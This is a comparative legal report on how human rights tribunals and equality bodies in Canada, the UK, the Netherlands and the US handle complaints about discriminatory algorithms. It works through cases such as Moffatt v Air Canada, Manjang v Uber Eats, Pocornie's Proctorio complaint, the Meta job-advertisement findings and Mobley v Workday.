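Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that Bill C-36 is not expected to take effect until about 2030. If so, people turned down by a bank's model will have to rely on the existing privacy law and the Human Rights Commission for several more years.

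## Going straight to a tribunal: Air Canada's chatbot, Uber and Lyft

British Columbia and Ontario have already removed the step that critics of the federal system most dislike. People have been able to file discrimination complaints directly with the province's human rights tribunal since 2003 in British Columbia and since 2008 in Ontario. Nadia could not use either tribunal because her bank is under federal jurisdiction, but someone whose insurer used a similar model could.

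### What replaced the commission's investigation

Under direct access, the tribunal itself does some screening. According to the BC Human Rights Tribunal's *Steps in the human rights complaint process*, the tribunal first checks whether a complaint arrived on time and describes possible discrimination. It rejects over 300 complaints a year because they don't describe possible discrimination. The respondent then answers in writing, a mediator tries to help the parties settle, and the parties exchange documents. The respondent can also ask the tribunal to dismiss the complaint without a hearing, and the tribunal dismisses more than 100 complaints a year this way. Over 500 complaints a year end in a settlement, and only about 40 end after a hearing.

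The tribunal has no investigators, so complainants have to work out which records they need, request them from the respondent, and ask the tribunal for an order if the respondent refuses. British Columbia's tribunal can also order records from a vendor that isn't a party to the complaint, but the complainant first has to find out that a vendor was involved.

Both provinces fund legal help to make up for the lack of a commission investigation. In Ontario, nearly 24,000 people sought help from the Human Rights Legal Support Centre in the year to March 2025. It represented almost 300 people at hearings and mediations, or about one in 80. Many of the others presumably needed only advice. In British Columbia, where a publicly funded clinic does similar work, complainants had representation 37% of the time between 2006 and 2016. The federal figure for 2025 was 47%, so most complainants go without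 a lawyer under either model.

Ontario also kept a human rights commission, but it no longer handles individual complaints. The commission develops policies, conducts public inquiries and takes part in strategic litigation, according to its *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy* (2025). It could hold an inquiry into hiring software that many employers use, but a rejected applicant with a case before the tribunal could not count on it to do so.

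### Queues and early dismissals

Direct access was quick in Ontario at first. By 2012 an average case took about 13 months, compared with five years or more under the old commission. But Laird, in *The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario*, reports that the backlog later doubled in six years to 9,527 cases in 2022–23, even though fewer people were applying.

Critics accuse Ontario's tribunal of reducing its backlog by dismissing cases without hearing them. Canadian HR Reporter's *Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario dismissing nearly all claims without a hearing* gives figures from Tribunal Watch Ontario, a watchdog group. The tribunal dismissed 1,083 applications as abandoned in 2023–24, up from 374 in 2017–18. It also granted 39 requests to reconsider a decision in 2023–24, 29 of them because of administrative errors, mostly failures to upload documents that applicants had sent.

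Tribunals Ontario, the agency that runs the tribunal, gives a milder account. Its *2024-2025 Annual Report* describes significant progress on timelines. Its spokesperson told Law360 Canada that abandoned applications made up 24% of those resolved in 2024–25, and that another 31% ended through mediation or similar methods (*Court decision points to continuing problems with Ontario's tribunal system*). Some people who abandon a case may have lost interest, but others probably missed a deadline because they had no lawyer. Tribunal Watch Ontario's *Court Slams Human Rights Tribunal Refusal to Hear Cases* (2026) reports that the province's Divisional Court has since ruled against a major part of the tribunal's approach to dismissing claims without a hearing.

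British Columbia's tribunal has had similar trouble. From 2020 to 2023 it received an average of 2,824 complaints a year and closed 1,322, according to The Tyee's *Chair BC Human Rights Tribunal Quits* (2026), so its backlog grew by about 1,500 a year. More money and a new strategy have slowed the growth since 2023. The BC Human Rights Tribunal's *News and updates* reports that the number of undecided dismissal applications fell from 314 in August 2023 to about 54 in March 2025. But complaints can be delayed at the first step, when the tribunal decides whether to accept them. CTV News' *BC man laments complaint wait times as human rights tribunal tackles backlog* describes a couple who complained after a grocery store's security staff mistook the woman for a shoplifter. More than a year later, the couple were still waiting for that decision.

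Direct access therefore doesn't guarantee a quick hearing, or any hearing, but it may give complainants evidence earlier. In British Columbia's list of steps, the parties exchange documents before the respondent applies for dismissal, whereas the federal Commission can dismiss a complaint before the complainant has a right to see any of the respondent's records.

### A chatbot's wrong answer about fares

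Another tribunal in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, decides small claims and can do so entirely in writing. Jake Moffatt used it after getting bad advice from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and claimed in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

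In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to think one part was more reliable than another.

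Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference in fares, or $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. (The two ticket prices add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award was apparently $10 too low.) Moffatt had no lawyer, and the decision came 15 months after Moffatt first requested a refund.

Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, and nobody established whether it used machine learning. This didn't matter, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and could compare it with the airline's policy. An Air Canada representative had also admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The legal question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care over what it told customers, so Moffatt didn't have to show why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, which model logs or training data might have explained.

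The tribunal didn't have the price of the bereavement fare. Moffatt recalled that an agent had quoted about $380 each way by telephone. Air Canada could easily have supplied the actual price but didn't, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different one. That kind of inference works well for a single number but would help Nadia much less, because a tribunal can't infer how a bank's model treated 2,000 applicants from the bank's silence.

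Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have needed Air Canada's record of the conversation, and the case would have been much harder. The award also did nothing for other customers. Air Canada had said it would use the complaint to update the chatbot, but Rivers ordered only the payment.

### Two complaints about ride-hailing platforms

Martin Bauer's complaint against Uber and Gurjot Sangha's against Lyft are relevant because both raised the question of whether human rights law covers a company that connects drivers and passengers through an app, although neither complaint depended on an AI model.

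Bauer uses a wheelchair and could not order an accessible vehicle through Uber in the Vancouver area. He complained in March 2020 and represented himself at a one-day video hearing in September 2022. As in Moffatt's case, the parties didn't dispute the main facts, because Uber agreed that it didn't offer the service. Uber's witness couldn't answer all of Bauer's questions at the hearing, so she answered the rest in writing a week later. That would also be a sensible way to handle technical questions about an AI system.

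In *Bauer v. Uber Canada Inc. and others* (2024), Uber argued before the BC Human Rights Tribunal that it only provided an app, which was not a "service" under the province's Human Rights Code. The tribunal disagreed. It ordered Uber to offer accessible rides in the area within a year and to pay Bauer $35,000, compared with the $20,000 maximum that the federal Tribunal can award for pain and suffering. The decision came almost four years after the complaint, and the tribunal apologised for the delay.

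Uber's other defence was that it already paid the province a fee for every trip in a vehicle that wasn't wheelchair-accessible. It argued that the legislature meant companies to pay this fee instead of providing accessible rides, while the tribunal thought the fee was an incentive to provide them. In *Uber Canada Inc. v. Bauer* (2025), a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected both interpretations. He found that the fee was meant to support accessible transport generally and help pay for regulation, and that it did not exempt Uber from the Code. But the tribunal's mistake about the fee had affected its view of whether accessible rides would cause Uber undue hardship, and the tribunal had made other legal errors. The judge therefore set aside the decision, including the $35,000 award. He sent the case back to the tribunal, which left Bauer without a final result five and a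 half years after he complained.

By the time the case reached court, Uber no longer disputed that the Code covered its ride-hailing service. This should make it harder for other platforms to avoid human rights law by describing themselves as software companies. It's less useful against a vendor like the one in Nadia's case, which sells its model to a bank and, unlike Uber, doesn't deal with the public.

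Sangha's case was about work. He alleges that Lyft removed him from its platform because passengers complained about his kirpan, a ceremonial dagger that is a mandatory religious article for Sikhs. Ontario's tribunal dismissed his application for lack of jurisdiction, finding that it did not concern employment or any other area that the province's Human Rights Code covers, and then refused to reconsider. According to the Human Rights Legal Support Centre's *Sangha v. Lyft Canada Inc* (2026), the centre asked a court to review the case, and the tribunal then reopened it and cancelled both decisions.

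The tribunal acknowledged that earlier rulings had interpreted employment broadly enough to include independent contractors and even volunteers. It should therefore have examined Sangha's actual relationship with Lyft before rejecting his case. It has not decided whether that relationship counts as employment or whether Lyft discriminated, and the parties can now go to mediation.

A mistake like this could be serious for a driver removed by an algorithm. If a tribunal dismisses the case for lack of jurisdiction before the parties exchange documents, the driver may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Sangha had lawyers who could challenge the dismissal, but the support centre can represent only a few hundred people a year.

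### A courier, his selfies and a hidden rule

The case most like Nadia's comes from Britain, where workers also take discrimination claims directly to a tribunal. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black man of African descent, delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire. The app regularly required him to take a selfie, which either Microsoft's face-recognition software or human reviewers compared with his profile photo. On 30 April 2021, Uber Eats permanently suspended him. It accused him in one message of sharing his account and told him in another that he had failed the face check. Manjang replied that the algorithm seemed racist and asked for a person to look at his photos. Uber's support staff upheld the suspension because of "continued mismatches".

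Manjang filed his claim on 1 October 2021. The following month, Uber gave a different explanation and asked the tribunal to strike out the claim without a full hearing, or to make him pay a deposit to continue. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) records Uber's account. Manjang had completed 43 checks. He chose the software for 36 of them and passed all 36. His only failure was in December 2020, when human reviewers decided that a selfie didn't match his profile. Uber later found the photo and concluded that it was dark but probably showed him. It attributed the suspension to unusual login attempts on his account in late April, and had restored his access in September.

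If Uber was right, the software that Manjang blamed had never rejected him. But he had no way to check. In February 2022 his lawyers asked Uber for:

- the pass rates for checks by software and by people;
- the ethnic makeup and training of the human reviewers;
- the steps Uber had taken to reduce discriminatory effects;
- details of the unusual activity on his account;
- the names of the people who suspended and reinstated him, and their reasons.

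Uber answered some of these questions and argued that it had no duty to disclose anything at that stage. In July 2022 the judge refused to strike out the claim or order a deposit. She called Uber's record of the photo checks "only one piece of the puzzle" and held that it would be unfair to decide the claim without full disclosure. She also let Manjang amend his claim to argue that the human checks put black couriers at a disadvantage. Without that amendment, he might have lost only because he guessed wrong about which part of the system had failed.

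According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), Uber then revealed that an algorithm called "Bounce" looked for device changes and for log-ins whose times and locations suggested that several people were sharing an account. Under a rule called "McFly", Uber deactivated any courier with four Bounce events and a past failed photo check. The reviewers' apparent mistake in December had therefore helped trigger an automatic suspension almost five months later.

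Under a rule like this, even a low error rate can matter. Suppose photo checks wrongly reject 1% of selfies from black couriers and 0.2% of those from white couriers. Over 43 checks, a black courier would have about a 35% chance of at least one wrongful rejection, compared with 8% for a white courier, if the checks are independent. Establishing such a difference would take the results of thousands of checks and information about the couriers' ethnic origins, so Manjang's record alone would not be enough.

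### The settlement and the equality commission's role

Uber asked the judge to reconsider, and in September 2023 she again refused to strike out the claim. Another judge had listed a 17-day hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled first. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that the parties did not disclose the amount. An Uber spokesperson said the photo check included "robust human review", although human reviewers had apparently made the mistake in December 2020.

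The settlement compensated Manjang, but the tribunal never compared pass rates for black and white couriers, examined Microsoft's software or decided whether the McFly rule was justified. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* notes that Microsoft had already acknowledged limits to the software's accuracy. That doesn't prove that the software harmed Manjang, particularly if he passed all 36 of its checks. Another courier who wanted to prove bias would have to start again, but could draw on the tribunal's published rulings, which describe the Bounce and McFly systems. Those details might have remained secret if the parties had settled in a confidential conciliation.

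The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* explains that the commission helped to fund Manjang's case under the Equality Act 2006, which allows it to assist victims of discrimination. His union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, also contributed. Manjang said he could not have challenged such a large company without this support.

In this role, Britain's equality commission helps with selected cases, but someone it declines to fund can still go to a tribunal, unlike a Canadian whose complaint the Human Rights Commission dismisses. The British funding pays for the claimant's own lawyers, whereas the Canadian Commission's lawyers represent the public interest.

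But the funding didn't give Manjang's lawyers an investigator's powers, so they had to rely on letters, requests for his personal data and the tribunal's disclosure process. In October 2022 Manjang asked Uber who had suspended him and why, and waited almost seven months for a substantive answer. Two years after he filed the claim, the judge still considered the process that led to his suspension unclear. The case settled after about two and a half years, roughly as long as an average federal complaint in Canada takes to reach the Tribunal.

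Funding a case also doesn't ensure that a tribunal will decide it. Manjang was entitled to accept compensation and end a long dispute, even though a judgment might have helped other couriers. The Canadian Human Rights Commission has more control over settlements, because it could refuse to approve one unless the company agreed to test its system for bias.

### Which AI complaints direct access suits

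Direct access works best when complainants can show the harm themselves, by saving the system's output or recording a failed attempt. The harm could be wrong advice from a chatbot, an automated telephone system that can't understand someone with a speech impairment, or an online form that rejects a person's legal name because it contains an unusual character. An investigator would add little in these cases, and a two-year wait for a referral would be hard to justify.

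It can also work when a company admits what its system does and disputes only whether this is lawful, as in Bauer's case. A written rule may be enough to prove what a system does. If an insurer's software automatically rejected everyone over 70, one page of documentation would show this, and the tribunal could go straight to the insurer's justification. The complainant would still have to know about the rule or obtain it through disclosure.

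Direct access helps much less when the only proof is a comparison between many people, as it often is after a loan refusal, a rejected job application or a failed face check. If Nadia could file directly with the federal Tribunal, she might get the bank's logs sooner, but she would still have to identify the right records and pay for the expert analysis. Unless a union, a legal clinic or a commission took on that work, she could reach a hearing years earlier and still lose for lack of proof.

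## Two Dutch complaints: exam software and Meta's job advertisements

In the Netherlands, Nadia might not need the bank's logs to make the bank answer her claim. Under European Union equality law, the burden of proof moves to the respondent once the complainant has presented facts that suggest discrimination. Complainants relied on this rule in two cases before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights because they had no access to the AI system involved. A student lost her main claim over exam software, and two campaign groups won a finding against Facebook's job advertisements.

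### One body that investigates and judges

The Institute handles a complaint from start to finish. It collects evidence from both sides, holds a hearing if it needs one, and publishes a reasoned judgment on whether the respondent discriminated. In Canada, the Commission and the Tribunal divide this work.

Organisations can complain on behalf of a group, and a company can ask about its own conduct. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) describes a request from the dating app Breeze, which suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged non-white users. The Institute accepted the company's assumptions about the algorithm and concluded that showing those users' profiles less often was indirect discrimination. It did not consider whether Breeze could justify the practice.

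The Institute's judgments are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, according to Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*. Dutch courts often take its opinions into account, according to the law firm Law & More's *Discrimination in recruitment*, but anyone seeking compensation must go to court. Even so, a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, reports that more than three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures. That is a good record for a body that can't give orders, though it doesn't show whether companies make expensive changes.

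### How the burden of proof shifts

Claimants can rarely produce statistics about an algorithm they cannot see, so the law doesn't expect them to. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch law article on collective action against biased algorithms, explains the rule, which works in four steps:

1. The complainant presents facts, and proves them if the respondent disputes them.
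2. The court or the Institute decides whether those facts are enough to presume discrimination.
3. If they are, the respondent must show that it did not discriminate. If a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the respondent can also try to justify the practice.
4. If the respondent fails, the complainant wins, even if nobody has established how the algorithm works.

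The first step still requires some evidence. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) quotes Farkas and O'Farrell, who write that claimants need "a set of facts that call for an explanation". One woman who misses a promotion is not enough. In *Danfoss* (1989), a union established a presumption of discrimination with a sample showing that the company's female employees earned less on average than the men. In August 2023 the Dutch Institute accepted much less evidence. A job applicant had received an automated rejection after entering only a name and an age, and the employer had not filled the vacancy, so little else could explain the rejection.

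The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kelly* (2011) and *Meister* (2012) that equality law gives claimants no right to see an employer's data or decision model. But a judge must take a refusal to disclose information into account. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a lack of transparency can itself justify shifting the burden of proof to the employer, although national law determines exactly when it shifts.

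Under the wording of EU law, the respondent must prove that there was no discrimination, but according to the Dutch article, it is generally agreed that an employer need only cast serious doubt on the presumption. If the presumption rests on a few victims, the employer may be able to do this by pointing to people from the same group whom the algorithm treated well. The burden then returns to the complainant, who is unlikely to prove the case if the algorithm is opaque. If the complainant has instead identified a suspicious variable, such as the length of someone's credit history, the employer needs broader statistics rather than a few favourable examples.

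Some scholars would accept a disparity as substantial if the protected group's success rate is at most 75% of the rate for others. Nadia's overall ratio of 70% meets that standard, but the ratio of 86% among applicants with similar incomes and debts does not. She would not have to meet the standard just to raise the presumption, but the bank would prefer to answer with the comparison among similar applicants.

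### A student whom the software did not detect

Robin Pocornie, who is Black, was a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2020–21. The university held exams online because of the pandemic and used a program called Proctorio to prevent cheating. Before students could see the questions, the program checked their webcam images for a face, using face detection, which is a simpler task than recognising whose face it is. Pocornie received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and several times she lost access to the questions during an exam and had to log in again.

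The university denied discriminating. It thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation, said it had received no similar complaints, and relied on assurances from Proctorio, the vendor, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). The lack of other complaints was weak evidence against discrimination, because a student who sees the message "room too dark" would probably blame the lighting before suspecting the software of racial bias.

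On 9 December 2022 the Institute issued an interim judgment in Pocornie's favour. Its press release, reposted as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives two facts that together raised the presumption:

- both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie problems on several occasions;
- academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin.

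The second fact came from general research, not evidence about Proctorio in particular. The Institute accepted this research because Pocornie had no effective way to examine the program, and the EU's Court of Justice had allowed claimants in that position to rely on more general data. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) had found similar problems in other exam software, with face-recognition errors that varied by race.

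The university had already offered some evidence, but the Institute found it inadequate. Proctorio said an outside party had tested the software and found no sign of discrimination, but the study was secret, so nobody else could check it. The university had also examined its login records, but had not sufficiently compared Pocornie's experience with that of other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence. This was the first case before the Institute in which anyone had raised a presumption of algorithmic discrimination.

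### The log data that answered her claim

The university then submitted a statistical analysis of the login data. In its final judgment of 17 October 2023, the Institute accepted that the university had not discriminated by using Proctorio. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* reports the university's argument that Pocornie had not had significantly more problems than other students taking the same exam. She took longer to get through the checks in one exam and had to restart during an exam, but the Institute attributed this to causes unrelated to her skin colour, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. News reports of the judgment give no login times or error counts, so readers cannot tell how close her figures were to the average.

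The Institute said Proctorio might still lead to discrimination in other situations. It did not blame the university for failing to test the software first. According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Institute accepted that the university had relied on the vendor's information under the pressure of the pandemic.

Pocornie did win on a second point. The Institute held that the university's seven-month delay in dealing with her complaint was discriminatory. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and promised to review how it handled complaints and whether it could responsibly hold exams remotely. The case took about 15 months from public reports of her complaint in July 2022, about half the average wait for a referral in Canada.

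The excuse about the vendor is hard to reconcile with what Dutch authorities say elsewhere. In September 2022 the education minister told parliament that institutions must make sure the software they use does not discriminate (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)*, 2022). The Institute itself tells employers that they are responsible if a recruitment algorithm discriminates (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, *Recruiter of computer?*). An emergency may excuse a university that had to move its exams online within weeks, but a bank that had used the same credit model for three years wouldn't have that excuse.

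### Why the comparison may have missed a bias

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom examined the university's analysis at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) objects that one of the university's own professors wrote the analysis, and argues that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination. The update also criticises the Institute for considering Pocornie's case in isolation instead of examining how the software worked on Black students in general.

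The objection about the professor's employer is less important, since an outsider could repeat a sound analysis if the university released the data. The objection about isolation is much stronger. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, 50 of them with dark skin, and the software fails to detect 40% of the dark-skinned students and 10% of the others at least three times. The problem would affect 20 dark-skinned students and 95 others, so a dark-skinned student with three failures would not look exceptional, even though the software would be four times as likely to cause this problem for dark-skinned students. The university would have to compare the two groups to discover that, and it may not have had information on students' skin colour.

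Logs can also omit what people do to make a system work. Jansen Reventlow (2023), in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, writes that Pocornie had to sit exams with a bright light shining in her face so that the software would detect her. A log might show a successful check without recording the light. If so, her figures would look normal partly because the light had made up for the fault. Jansen Reventlow, a lawyer, also objects that the university relied mainly on Proctorio's word about whether the software discriminated. Proctorio denies that the software works less well on darker skin.

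None of this proves that Pocornie should have won. The Institute had to decide what happened to her, and a bad connection may have caused the restart. But comparing one complainant with everybody else cannot rule out indirect discrimination, which is about how a practice affects a group. The Institute seems to recognise that measurement is a problem. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that the Institute has since asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, how well statistical methods detect discrimination and whether they fit the law.

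### Test advertisements on Facebook

The complaint against Meta began with evidence about groups. Global Witness, a campaign organisation, published real job advertisements on Facebook and recorded who saw them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta* reports that the Dutch and French tests ran for two-day periods and that the results came from Facebook's Ad Manager, which shows advertisers whom they have reached. Global Witness therefore needed no access to the algorithm.

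In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Institute. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, gives two examples in *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. Women made up 97% of the Facebook audience for the receptionist advertisement, and men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic advertisement.

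Averages across several countries were less extreme. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men received 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, while women received 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs. These averages made it unlikely that the Dutch results were an accident.

Meta might reasonably answer that more men than women want to be mechanics. An earlier audit, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), was better designed to address that objection. Researchers advertised delivery jobs at Domino's and Instacart, which had similar requirements but attracted different proportions of men and women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men, matching the existing workforce, while LinkedIn showed no such skew. This suggests that differences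 in qualifications do not fully explain Facebook's results and that a platform can deliver job advertisements without the same skew.

### What Meta did not explain

On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex. It treated the display of job advertisements as a service under Dutch equality law and considered the tests enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The algorithm learns from what users click, so if women click on receptionist jobs more often, Facebook may show those jobs to more women and receive still more clicks from them. Meta acknowledged that data about gender could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that using this data could reinforce stereotypes.

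Meta also said publicly that it does not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. The tests, however, concerned how Facebook chose an audience after an advertiser had placed an advertisement. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*, the Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotyped users and to take steps to neutralise the effect, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

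The duty in *Ewert* was similar but came from a prison statute, whereas the Dutch Institute derived Meta's duty from general equality law. If the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal took the Institute's approach, Nadia's bank could not defend itself by saying it had never looked at approval rates by origin.

HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* describes the judgment as an order to change the algorithm, which overstates the Institute's powers. The two complainants said they were considering further steps and would be willing to work with Meta on a fairer system. No Dutch court appears to have ordered Meta to make changes since then. Facebook had agreed to develop a new delivery system to settle a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements, so the company can make such changes when a government sues it.

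The tests also persuaded the French Defender of Rights, which found indirect sex discrimination on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. In a wire report carried by LexisNexis, Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing our options". The burden of proof helped the campaigners win both cases, but the French decision, like the Dutch one, was only a recommendation and could not force Meta to change its system.

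### Pocornie's evidence under Canadian law

Prima facie discrimination is harder to establish than the Dutch presumption of discrimination. Under the *Moore* test, Pocornie would have had difficulty proving that her skin colour was a factor. The Tribunal can draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, but general research on face detection might not relate closely enough to her own exams. After *Ennis*, the Commission might also have dismissed her complaint before it reached the Tribunal. A Canadian complaint could therefore fail for lack of evidence at the stage where the Dutch Institute required the university to provide evidence.

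If the complaint had reached the Tribunal, however, Pocornie would have had an advantage she lacked in the Netherlands, because the university would have had to disclose relevant records whether or not they helped its case. The Dutch rule gives a respondent a strong reason to produce evidence but lets it choose evidence that favours it. The university submitted a professor's analysis, which Bits of Freedom could criticise, but Bits of Freedom could not make the university run a different comparison. A presumption therefore works best together with disclosure. The complainant could use the presumption to get past screening and then use the logs to check the respondent's answer.

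Even in the Netherlands, the bank's rejection of Nadia's loan application would not be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. She would also need research showing that similar credit models disadvantage immigrants, or evidence from other rejected applicants. Her case would be stronger if the bank refused to explain its decision. It would be hard to test the bank the way Global Witness tested Facebook, because that would take hundreds of invented loan applications, and the bank checks applicants' identities.

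A threshold this low could let in more complaints than the Canadian bodies could fully investigate. Researchers have found bias in many kinds of AI system, so almost anyone with a protected characteristic who received a bad result could cite a relevant study. But the Dutch interim judgment led only to a request for better evidence within ten weeks. The Canadian Commission could make a similar request during screening and treat the lack of a verifiable answer as a reason for referral. A bank with a sound model and good records should be able to answer fairly cheaply.

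### When the vendor holds the data

Meta built the algorithm it used, so unlike most deployers, it could not blame anyone else for a lack of information. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards points out in Utrecht University's *Discriminated by an algorithm* that the accused party may refuse to explain an algorithm because its creator owns the rights, or avoid responsibility by saying it only uses the algorithm.

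The Pocornie case shows that a presumption can work without the vendor's data if the deployer holds the right logs. The university could not rely on Proctorio's secret study, so it analysed its own login records. Nadia's bank is in an even better position because it has the results for all 2,000 applicants. If it could establish their origins, it could compare the model's results for the two groups without the training data.

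A presumption is harsher on a deployer that receives almost no information from its vendor. Suppose an airline uses an outside company's face check, and the vendor keeps the images and scores and sends back only "pass" or "fail". If a passenger raised a presumption of racial discrimination, the airline could not explain the failure without the vendor's help, and would lose if the vendor refused. That might be unfair if the software was accurate, but the airline chose the vendor and could have insisted on a contract that gave it access to test results, which the passenger could not. A small trucking firm or First Nation government has less bargaining power, so a tribunal might reasonably accept an independent test that the vendor commissioned for all its customers, provided the complainant's expert could check it.

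The incentive disappears if deployers can just repeat what the vendor told them. The Institute was right to reject Proctorio's unpublished study in 2022, but its later leniency about the university's failure to test the software gives deployers less reason to demand evidence before they buy. Even under a strict rule, if the vendor refuses to cooperate, the passenger could win against the airline without anyone finding out whether the software is biased, and other airlines could keep using it.

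## Mobley v. Workday: an American agency stage that the complainant can leave

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used hiring software from Workday, an American vendor. When all of them turned him down, he sued Workday, not the employers. Like a Canadian complainant, he first had to take his complaint to a commission. The commission dismissed it, but he could still go to court under American law.

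### How the exit works

A worker first files a charge (a complaint) with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. The agency may investigate, and according to its guidance, it can issue a subpoena for documents, testimony or access to premises if the employer refuses to cooperate, whereas a Canadian investigator needs a warrant.

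If the EEOC finds reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, it invites both sides to conciliation. If conciliation fails, the agency can sue the employer or give the worker a notice of right to sue. If it finds no reasonable cause, it dismisses the charge and gives the worker the same notice. Under EEOC guidance, the worker has 90 days from receiving the notice to file a lawsuit in federal court.

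Workers don't have to wait for the agency to finish, either. They must generally give it 180 days to deal with a charge about race, sex or disability before asking for the notice. Someone alleging age discrimination needs no notice and can sue 60 days after filing the charge.

Neither the EEOC nor the Canadian Human Rights Commission can decide that an employer discriminated. They differ mainly in the effect of a dismissal. If the Canadian Commission dismissed Nadia's complaint, she could only seek judicial review. She couldn't sue the bank, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Seneca College v. Bhadauria* (1981) that human rights legislation rules out a separate lawsuit for discrimination. An American judge considers the worker's claim afresh, whatever the agency concluded.

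### The charge and the first dismissal

Mobley is African American, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He alleged that he met the requirements for the jobs, one of which closely matched work he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Mobley filed his charge in June 2021. The EEOC dismissed it on 22 November 2022, according to Duane Morris' *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024). He spent 17 months at the agency and could have asked to leave after about six months. In Canada, the average time before a referral is more than two and a half years. Mobley sued in February 2023, close to the 90-day limit.

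The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the federal court in northern California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that discrimination law covered Workday or that a specific practice had caused a disparity. The court let him amend the complaint, and he added details about his applications and rejections.

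In April 2024 the EEOC submitted a brief supporting Mobley, whose charge it had dismissed. According to Lexis Legal News, Workday objected that the brief "advocates for Plaintiff". The EEOC's support didn't necessarily contradict its dismissal, because an agency can close a charge without rejecting the legal theory behind it. But in Canada, the dismissal would probably have left no case for the commission to support.

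### When a vendor is liable

Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that discrimination law did not cover it. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants.

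This does not make every software company liable. If a manager uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley, by contrast, alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everybody who attended a historically black college, but the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

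Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. Lin let his claims of disparate impact (the American term for indirect discrimination) proceed.

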